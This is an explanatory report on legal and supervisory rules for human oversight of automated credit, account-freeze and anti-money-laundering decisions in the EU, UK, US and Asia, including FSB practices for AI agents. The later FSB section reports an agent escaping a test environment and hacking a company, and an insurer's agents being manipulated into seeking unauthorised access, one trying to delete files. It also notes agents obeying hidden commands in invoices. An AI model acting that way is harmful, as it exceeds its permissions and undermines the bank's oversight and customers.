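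How the Act applies to systems that only prepare information is also uncertain. It exempts some listed systems that perform a narrow or preparatory task, but never those that profile people. The language model that misread the nurse's payslips did not score her, so a bank might argue that it was exempt. But its error caused the refusal, and a regulator could reply that the payslip reader and the scorecard form one credit system, in which case the exemption would not apply.

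### How the AI Act fits with banking law

Banks already assess borrowers under banking and consumer law. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) compared these rules with the EU AI Act and found no significant contradictions. Hogan Lovells cautions that this does not mean the rules integrate seamlessly. Even if a bank can comply with both, doing so may be difficult, and evidence prepared for one supervisor may not satisfy another.

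The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further than either the AI Act or Article 22. It gives borrowers the right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for an explanation, give their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The right applies even when the decision is not based solely on automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid the request by showing that a clerk took part. The directive's national rules apply from 20 November 2026 and do not cover mortgages.

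### Human intervention in anti-money-laundering decisions

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, published on EUR-Lex, will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5) allows automated decisions, with or without AI, but requires "meaningful human intervention" in three kinds of decision:

- starting, refusing or continuing a relationship with a customer
- carrying out or refusing an occasional transaction, meaning one for somebody who is not an established customer
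- making the checks on a customer stricter or lighter

The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a report of suspicion to the authorities. The bank may use only data obtained under the regulation's rules on customer checks.

The list includes favourable decisions, which could matter a lot to banks that open accounts through an app. If a bank opens 2,000 accounts a day and someone must spend five minutes on each before it opens, the bank needs about 24 people, each working seven productive hours a day. It needs far fewer if "subject to" human intervention only means that a person must be available to correct the software. The intervention's stated purpose is to ensure an accurate and appropriate decision, which seems to favour the stricter reading, but the regulation does not define "meaningful" or say when the person must act.

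Unlike American law, the regulation requires banks to keep a record of each assessment of suspicious activity for five years, whether or not it led to a report. The record must include the information the bank considered.

Banks that pool information about suspicious customers may share results generated by AI, machine learning or algorithms only if those processes had adequate human oversight. The rule requires supervision of the process, but does not obviously require a person to review every result.

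### The UK's reform

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, took full effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

A British bank can now generally let software refuse a loan without first finding a legal exception. It must give the customer information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A bank in the EU that relies on the contract exception must offer much the same things, so the practical difference for a refused borrower may be smaller than it seems. The main change is that the British bank no longer has to show that automation was necessary.

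Stricter rules remain for significant decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A bank also may not make a significant decision solely by software if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for using personal data for purposes that include preventing crime. A bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically would therefore need a different legal ground, such as a legal obligation.

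The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone applying this test to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a consultation on new guidance. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, so it is unclear whether a British credit agency's score could itself be a decision.

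### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American credit law focuses on making lenders explain their refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

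The duty to give reasons applies whether the lender used a person, a scorecard or a neural network. It is part of the statute, so it would remain even if a regulator withdrew its guidance on complex models. But federal law gives no general right to have a person reconsider a credit decision, so an applicant could receive accurate reasons within seconds and find nobody at the bank with the authority to change the outcome.

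### A loan refused on a bought-in score

Suppose a man in Germany applies for a €10,000 loan. The bank buys his credit score from an agency, and its software refuses him because the score is too low. The refusal is an automated decision by the bank. If the bank relies heavily on such scores, the agency has made an automated decision as well.

A loan applicant should ask the credit agency how it produced his score, and the bank which threshold it applied. He can also ask the bank for a human review. A loan officer could approve the loan despite the score, but only the agency can recalculate the score. If the agency used a debt that he had already repaid, correcting that entry would help him with every later lender, whereas the loan officer's approval would cover only this loan.

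If the bank lets its loan officers approve applicants with low scores, and they often do, the bank may no longer draw strongly on the score. The agency may then no longer be making a decision about the applicant, even though its software and the score are the same. An agency that sells scores to 100 lenders could therefore be making decisions for some of them but not others. Since the agency cannot easily monitor how each lender uses its scores, its safest course is to prepare explanations for everyone it scores.

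In the United States, the bank would send the applicant a notice with its reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on an agency's report must also name the agency and state that the agency did not make the decision. SCHUFA argued unsuccessfully that it, too, did not make the lender's decision.

### An account frozen by a monitoring system

In the next case, points-based monitoring software freezes a customer's account on a Friday evening, and an analyst reviews the freeze on Monday. The customer cannot pay her rent or buy food over the weekend. This probably affects her significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, and the analyst's review comes too late to make the freeze a human decision. The bank would need an exception, most likely a law that authorises the freeze and provides safeguards. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of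 what such a law may authorise.

From July 2027, the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will bar a bank from carrying out a transaction that it knows or suspects is connected to criminal proceeds until it has reported its suspicion and followed any instructions from the authorities. If the authorities do not instruct otherwise within three working days of the report, the bank may carry out the transaction after assessing the risks. The rule clearly covers suspicious transactions, but it less clearly authorises software to freeze the whole account before any person has formed a suspicion.

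Article 76(5) does not fill this gap, because its list does not include a temporary freeze. It does cover a refusal to maintain the relationship, so the bank would need meaningful human intervention to close the account. A customer could have a stronger claim to human involvement when the bank closes an account she has stopped using than when it cuts her off from her wages for a weekend. A court might treat a long freeze as a refusal to maintain the relationship, but the regulation sets no minimum length.

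The customer may also learn very little about the reason for a freeze. A bank is not allowed to tell her that it is assessing her transactions as suspicious, or that it has sent or might send a report. If a fraud alert caused the freeze, the bank can usually explain that it wanted to check whether she had made a payment. If a suspicion of money laundering caused it, an honest explanation could be the crime of tipping off in some countries. This secrecy makes an early review by a person more important, because the customer cannot correct a mistake she isn't told about.

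American adverse-action notices would not normally help, since a freeze on an ordinary current account is not a credit decision.

### A refusal confirmed by a clerk in 30 seconds

If software recommends refusing a loan and a clerk clicks "confirm" after 30 seconds, she can confirm 840 refusals in seven hours. Those decisions may still be "solely" automated, depending on whether her involvement is real. Neither the GDPR nor the British Act sets a minimum time for the review.

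Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk can confirm in thirty seconds that an applicant is 16 and too young to borrow. Comparing the nurse's recorded income with her payslips takes longer, so the clerk's click on her application should not count as human involvement.

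The GDPR requires the bank to show that it complied. A log recording that the clerk had the file open for 30 seconds would be weak evidence, and so would a low override rate. Stronger evidence would be that clerks regularly catch planted errors, have the applicant's documents on the same screen, and can approve a loan without asking a manager. Under the British Act's rules for intelligence services, a human need only have had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The clerk would pass this much easier test, but it does not apply to banks.

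If a clerk almost always follows a score bought from a credit agency, the agency's calculation could still be an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment, however long and carefully she reviews each file. In the United States, the lender must give the applicant notice of its reasons whether or not a clerk was involved.

The GDPR also gives banks an incentive to add clerks like her. If a bank can persuade a court that a person made the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the right to an explanation that depends on it may not apply either. The Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act reduce this incentive, since both can give the borrower a right to an explanation even when a person took part. Some incentive remains because a bank that adds a nominal reviewer still avoids having to justify the automation itself.

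## What supervisors expect of a bank's oversight

Bank supervisors can find out whether a model misjudged thousands of applicants, which a borrower challenging her own refusal cannot do. They read the bank's test results, interview the people who ran the tests and ask what managers did next. They judge how well the bank controls its systems as a whole, so a bank can do badly in an examination even if no customer has complained.

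Statutes and regulations bind banks, and supervisors can fine a bank that breaks them. Guidance describes what supervisors consider good practice, and a bank can depart from it if its own approach works. American supervisors' general power to act against "unsafe or unsound" practices blurs this distinction somewhat. The OCC cited such practices in its 2024 order against Bank of America.

### The American guidance of April 2026

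On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which had been the main American text on the subject since 2011. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models used for Bank Secrecy Act compliance. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the handbook OCC examiners had used for models.

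The agencies want banks to supervise each model according to its materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. They generally consider models that help a bank meet legal requirements to be riskier than others, so a bank should not treat a model that ranks money-laundering alerts as minor just because its errors cost the bank no money.

The central idea, carried over from SR 11-7, is effective challenge, meaning critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. A lawyer may be independent but unable to follow the statistics, while a statistician whose bonus depends on the model's launch is not independent. A skilled, independent team may still lack standing if managers don't have to respond to its reports. Bank of America found many missed reports when it tested below its threshold, yet it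 left the threshold unchanged for years, so the testing did not amount to effective challenge.

A supervisor can check from the bank's records whether managers act on reviewers' findings. If reviewers raised 40 serious findings in two years and managers changed nothing, either the findings were poor or the reviewers had no influence.

The guidance divides validation, the work of checking whether a model performs as expected, into three parts:

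- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data. They might ask why a fraud model ignores the age of the recipient's account.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's output with what happened, as banks do when they count losses larger than value at risk.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works when products, customers or markets change.

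Below-threshold testing and planted alerts are partial substitutes for outcomes analysis in money laundering detection. The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis for models that rely heavily on expert judgement, to test that judgement.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely until reviewers have finished. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new text lets the timing depend on the model. A bank with 2,000 models can therefore spend less time on trivial ones, but a manager can also more easily postpone an awkward review.

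### How much force the guidance has

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but a smaller bank may still need the guidance if it relies on many complex models.

The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism. Regulations from 2021 already prevented them from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so this changes less than it seems to. A footnote in SR 26-2 also preserves their power to act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

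If a bank has used a credit model for four years without validating it, an examiner who wants to criticize the bank has to show that the lack of validation broke a law or made the bank unsafe, for example because the model underestimated defaults on a large loan book. Failure to follow SR 26-2 is not enough on its own. This protects banks from criticism over paperwork, but it may also delay action, because the harm from an unvalidated model is easiest to show after it has happened.

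### What the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes simple arithmetic and some software that follows fixed rules. An alert like the bakery's might involve four technologies, of which only one clearly falls within the guidance:

| Task | Technology | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert | Points chosen by staff | Probably not |
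| Rank it | Machine-learning model | Yes |
| Collect the records | AI agent | No |
| Write the summary | Language model | No |

The excluded systems still need controls. The agencies expect a bank to use its general risk management to decide which controls they need, and the Bank Secrecy Act applies whatever technology the bank chooses. But banks and examiners now have no shared US guidance on how to validate an agent. In April the agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", but that would only collect comments and would not fill the gap by itself.

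### Whether a points-based system is a model

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes deterministic, rule-based software only if no such theory underpins the software's "design or use". This exclusion matters because the failures at Bank of America involved a points-based system.

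The system that gave the bakery 85 points is probably not a model if staff chose the 40, 25 and 20 points from experience. It probably is one if a statistician estimated them from past cases, provided the system counts as complex. It is harder to classify if staff chose the points by judgement but the bank set the threshold of 70 with the help of statistical samples of cases that scored below it, because statistical theory then arguably underpins the system's use.

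Oddly, under that reading, a bank that tests its rules properly might bring them under the guidance, while a bank that relies on guesswork would not. SR 11-7 defined a model more broadly, to include mathematical methods with inputs based on expert judgement as long as the output was a number, so a points-based score was more likely to count as a model before April 2026.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) avoids much of this problem. Its 2023 statement on model risk, SS1/23, asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rules and algorithms that materially affect decisions, even if they are not models. This is the better approach for alerts because a badly chosen threshold can leave suspicious payments unreviewed, whether an algorithm or staff set it.

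An American bank can adopt the same policy voluntarily. Even if it doesn't, it has a legal reason to test the system, because its anti-money-laundering programme must include independent testing.

### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

By law, that programme must include internal controls, independent testing, a designated compliance officer and training. Banks must also check their customers. On 10 April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed what it called a fundamental reform of these requirements. It wants programmes to produce more useful results for law enforcement, and the proposal would give it a larger role in supervision and enforcement alongside the banking agencies.

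The proposal follows a long debate about what examiners should reward. When FinCEN asked for views on effectiveness in 2020, it received 111 comments. Many supported judging programmes by their effectiveness, but commenters also complained that examiners' unclear or inconsistent expectations made it hard to set priorities. A bank that moves 50 analysts from small cash deposits to suspected trafficking networks may file fewer reports. It will hesitate to move them if an examiner might treat the drop as a failure.

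The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires the Treasury to publish national priorities and examiners to assess banks' use of them. It also requires that people in the United States, within reach of American supervisors, remain responsible for a bank's anti-money-laundering programme and perform the duty to maintain it. A bank can buy an agent from a supplier or run alert reviews from a centre abroad, but it cannot transfer responsibility for the programme to either. It is less clear how much of the daily work it may transfer.

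The proposal also makes a bank's use of AI a factor in enforcement. Whether this improves oversight will depend on what banks get credit for. If adoption alone counted, a bank that installed a machine-learning model and never sampled the alerts the model closed would look better than one that kept its points-based rules and tested cases below the alert threshold every quarter. Yet only the second bank would know what its system was missing. Giving credit for measured results would avoid this problem.

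Comments were due by 9 June 2026. Banks must follow the existing programme rules until a final rule takes effect, so a bank should not cut its testing in anticipation of the reform.

### The FSB's twelve practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has gone further than the American agencies on AI agents, though it cannot impose binding rules. It consulted on its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June 2026 and published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the twelve final practices and notes that they are voluntary.

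Four of them concern the whole organisation. The board of directors should align the use of AI with the bank's strategy and risk appetite. The bank should assign clear responsibilities, include AI in its existing risk management and keep its skills and controls up to date. In the June text, the FSB suggested that a board could prohibit certain uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas.

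The other eight cover the life of a single system. The bank assesses the risk, selects suitable technology, checks the data, considers how well people can explain the results, tests and monitors performance, and arranges human oversight. It also protects the system against cyberattacks and manages its dependence on outside suppliers.

The practice on human oversight is the most detailed treatment of the subject by an international financial body. In the June version, the FSB called oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasted this with box-ticking. It described six common forms:

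| Form | What people do |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision |
| Human on the loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from software that watches other software |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits |
| Kill switch | Halt the system, or return its work to people in stages |
| Contestability | Hear appeals from customers |

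The FSB uses the term "kill switch" for any AI system, while banks have traditionally used it for trading. The FSB's staged version would suit alert review, where an immediate shutdown could leave thousands of alerts with no one to read them.

The June text also advised banks to have each system monitored by staff who did not build it, and to investigate reviewers who nearly always approve an agent's recommendations or very often override them. For agents that handle money, the suggested controls included two human authorisations above a certain amount and no direct access to payment systems.

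### What changed between June and October

In its June draft, the FSB suggested listing actions that an agent must never take and others that need human approval, such as high-risk steps or steps outside the agent's original task. In the final version, the FSB describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek press report, adds that the intensity of oversight should also depend on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

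The change is one of emphasis, but it lets supervisors ask a bank for a written list of triggers and test whether the software follows it. Suppose the invented bank requires approval for any closure that involves an earlier SAR, a high-risk country or more than $100,000, and these conditions cover 15% of its 10,090 daily alerts. At five minutes each, the approvals take 18 analysts instead of the 120 needed to approve every closure. If 70 of the day's 90 justified alerts meet a trigger, catching the other 20 depends on the agent and on whatever sampling the bank does. The examiner should then ask how the bank estimated that number.

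In its final report, the FSB also dropped its June suggestion that banks with a growing number of agents adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". It warns instead that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It also points out that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

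The comparison with employees was somewhat useful because agents, like staff, need individual identities and limited access to records. But a good record is weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for an employee. An analyst who has handled 5,000 alerts well will probably handle the next one well, and she can usually tell when an instruction makes no sense. An agent with the same record may fail when its supplier updates the language model or when it reads a hidden command in a customer's invoice. A bank also cannot deter an agent with a warning or a lower bonus.

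The FSB attributed the stronger text on agents to comments on its draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks involved. According to CNA, policymakers had also been worried by incidents including one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The FSB's report includes a case closer to banking, described by DIGIT, in which a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

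### Objections from industry and others

More than 120 organisations and individuals responded to the draft, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026). They included JPMorgan Chase, UBS, the main banking associations, many companies that sell AI or advice about it, and a few public-interest groups such as Better Markets and Finance Watch.

Large firms worried mainly that the voluntary practices would become binding rules. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, asked for an approach based on principles that would apply to any technology, and did not want the practices to become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). The concern is reasonable. The law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises international firms to compare their own controls with them (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI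 Adoption*, 2026). If every large bank does so, a bank that ignores a practice will have to explain why, even though no law requires the practice.

MSP Advisory made the opposite objection, arguing that the draft "names agentic risks precisely, then governs them with the weakest tools available". The FSB had conceded that people cannot monitor large numbers of agents in real time, and that detecting an agent's errors may require another agent. MSP Advisory saw these passages as admissions that the traditional model of control breaks down.

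The criticism is fair of live monitoring, but a person does not have to keep pace with the software to limit an agent's access, approve irreversible steps in advance or check random samples of its work. The October text on approval triggers is a step toward such controls, though how strong it proves will depend on whether supervisors ask for evidence that the triggers catch the right cases.

### Europe, Asia and Canada

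In the EU, banks may use their own credit models to calculate how much capital they need if supervisors approve. Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation then legally requires them to combine a statistical model with human judgement, review the ratings it assigns, and consider relevant information that the model lacks. This fits the evidence from lending experiments, in which people helped most when they had such information. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, explains how it interprets such rules in a guide that it revised in July 2025 to cover machine learning.

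The British authorities have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In a letter summarised in Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round Up* (2026), the Bank of England and the PRA said their work on AI includes the biennial survey, industry roundtables, a forthcoming report from a consortium on AI risks, and international standards.

In Singapore, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, separate from its voluntary framework for checking agents' actions as they happen. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has encouraged banks to use more AI in money-laundering monitoring, and in September 2024 asked them to study whether it could improve their systems. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply a new guideline on models, E-23, from May 2027. E-23's definition of a model includes methods based on judgement, so it could well cover a points-based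 system that falls outside SR 26-2 in the United States.

| Authority | Status and date | Who is accountable | What human oversight must include | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Binding capital rules; non-binding guide, revised July 2025 | The bank's management body and senior management | Review of model-based credit ratings, using information the model lacks | The guide concerns capital models, including machine learning |
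| PRA (UK) | Supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital | A named senior manager | Independent validation, and limits or adjustments for weak models | The statement has no separate expectations |
| FCA (UK) | Existing binding rules, including the Consumer Duty of July 2023 | Senior managers, each for their own area | No set form, but firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers | The same rules as for other technology |
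| MAS (Singapore) | Guidelines proposed in November 2025 | Board and senior management | Stronger controls where AI has more impact, is more complex or the bank relies on it more | Included in the proposal |
| HKMA (Hong Kong) | Principles of 2019; circular on generative AI for customers, August 2024 | Board and senior management | A person in control of generative AI that deals with customers, at least in the early stages | The circular has no separate rules |
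| OSFI (Canada) | Guideline E-23, issued September 2025, effective May 2027 | Senior management, with assigned roles for each model | Review, approval and monitoring in proportion to the model's risk | The definition of a model includes AI methods |

A bank can meet most of the expectations in this table without a person approving each decision. The exceptions are narrow, such as the early use of generative AI with customers in Hong Kong. All six authorities place responsibility with senior people, and they differ mainly in how personal that responsibility is.

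### The personal accountability of senior managers

The UK has the most developed system. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The authorities can fine her when the bank breaks a rule in her area, but only if they show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

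In a case involving conventional software, the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the supplier responsible for the move.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent. Suppose a supplier updates the language model behind a bank's alert agent, and the agent starts to close alerts that should lead to a SAR. The head of financial crime could strongly defend her oversight if the contract required notice of updates, her team retested the agent after each one, and she acted on the results. She would have difficulty defending it by pointing to the agent's complexity if she had accepted the supplier's assurance and asked for no tests.

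Other jurisdictions have looser or newer rules. Since January 2026, EU law has required banks to keep a statement of each senior manager's duties and a map of who is responsible for what. Singapore has guidelines on individual accountability. The United States has no general equivalent, though its authorities can penalise individuals, as FinCEN did with U.S. Bancorp's former chief operational risk officer.

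Holding senior managers personally liable partly addresses Green's objection that reviewers take the blame for faulty systems, because these managers can delay a model's launch or pay for more reviewers. But liability can also make managers too cautious. An executive who risks a fine for adopting a new system, but rarely for keeping an old one, has a reason to keep a weak points-based system. Supervisors can correct this only by also asking managers to justify the systems they have kept.

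### Principles or prescription

Authorities that rely on principles rather than detailed rules have good reasons. Technology changes faster than rules do, and the FSB replaced its own advice on "synthetic employees" within about four months. Banks also differ, so requiring a second reviewer for every loan might be sensible for 20 large company loans a week but pointless for 10,000 credit card applications a day. And a bank can follow a detailed rule without overseeing anything. If the law required a person to approve every closed alert, a bank could comply by having someone spend two seconds clicking through each one.

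When rules use a word like "appropriate", a bank under pressure to save money can decide that its current staff meets the standard, and supervisors may then need years to prove otherwise. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for a wait-and-see approach to AI and called for practical guidance on how existing rules apply to it, including those on senior managers' accountability. Banks sometimes want more detail too, as the complaints to FinCEN about inconsistent examiners show.

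Trading already has specific rules. A supervisor can easily check whether a firm has the maximum order value and kill switch that EU rules require. But requiring a limit does not ensure that the limit is sensible, as Citigroup's hard block on individual orders showed.

This suggests that supervisors should prescribe the evidence a bank must produce and leave the method to the bank. They could require every large bank to write down how many missed cases it will tolerate, test a sample of cases below its thresholds each year, plant alerts with known answers, and report the results to them in confidence. A bank could use points, machine learning or agents, and choose its own staffing, but it could no longer claim not to know what it was missing. Annual samples of several hundred cases could be a burden for small banks, so a size limit like the one in SR 26-2 would make sense.

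### Running one agent in six places

Suppose the invented bank wants to use the same alert agent in New York, London, Frankfurt, Singapore, Hong Kong and Toronto. Building one set of controls to the strictest common standard and adding local requirements would be simpler than writing six sets.

A bank's oversight should begin with an inventory of every system that affects an alert, whether or not local guidance calls it a model. For the bakery's alert, the inventory would list the points-based rules, the ranking model, the agent and the language model that writes the summary. If the New York office listed only the systems SR 26-2 covers, it could omit three of these four, and Toronto would need a different list starting in May 2027.

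For each system, the bank then needs a small file of evidence:

- the executive responsible for it, and a person with authority in each country
- the actions it may never take and those that need approval, with the software settings that enforce them
- a validation by people who did not build it, including the findings and what managers changed
- results from planted alerts and from random samples of closed ones, separately for each country
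- the supplier's duty to announce changes, and the tests that follow each change

Results by country matter because an agent that reads English invoices well may misread Chinese ones, and a good global average could hide this. The bank also has to keep some decisions local. The BSA officer remains responsible for reports in the United States, and American confidentiality rules generally prevent the bank from sharing those reports with affiliates abroad. A reviewer in Singapore may therefore not be able to see that the New York office has already reported the same customer. The agent must follow the same rules, so it needs separate access rights in each country rather than one account that can read everything.

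Local law adds further requirements. In Frankfurt, anti-money-laundering rules that apply from July 2027 require the bank to provide meaningful human intervention when it refuses a customer. The bank must also meet the AI Act's duties if it uses the same technology for credit scoring. In London, a senior manager's responsibilities must include the agent.

The hardest moment will probably be a routine update, such as when the supplier replaces the language model. The bank should then stop automatic closures in all six places and return those alerts to people until the agent has passed its tests again. It can do so only if it has kept enough trained analysts. A bank that dismissed them when the agent arrived would have to choose between a growing backlog and an untested system. Its supervisors should ask about that choice before they ask about the model.
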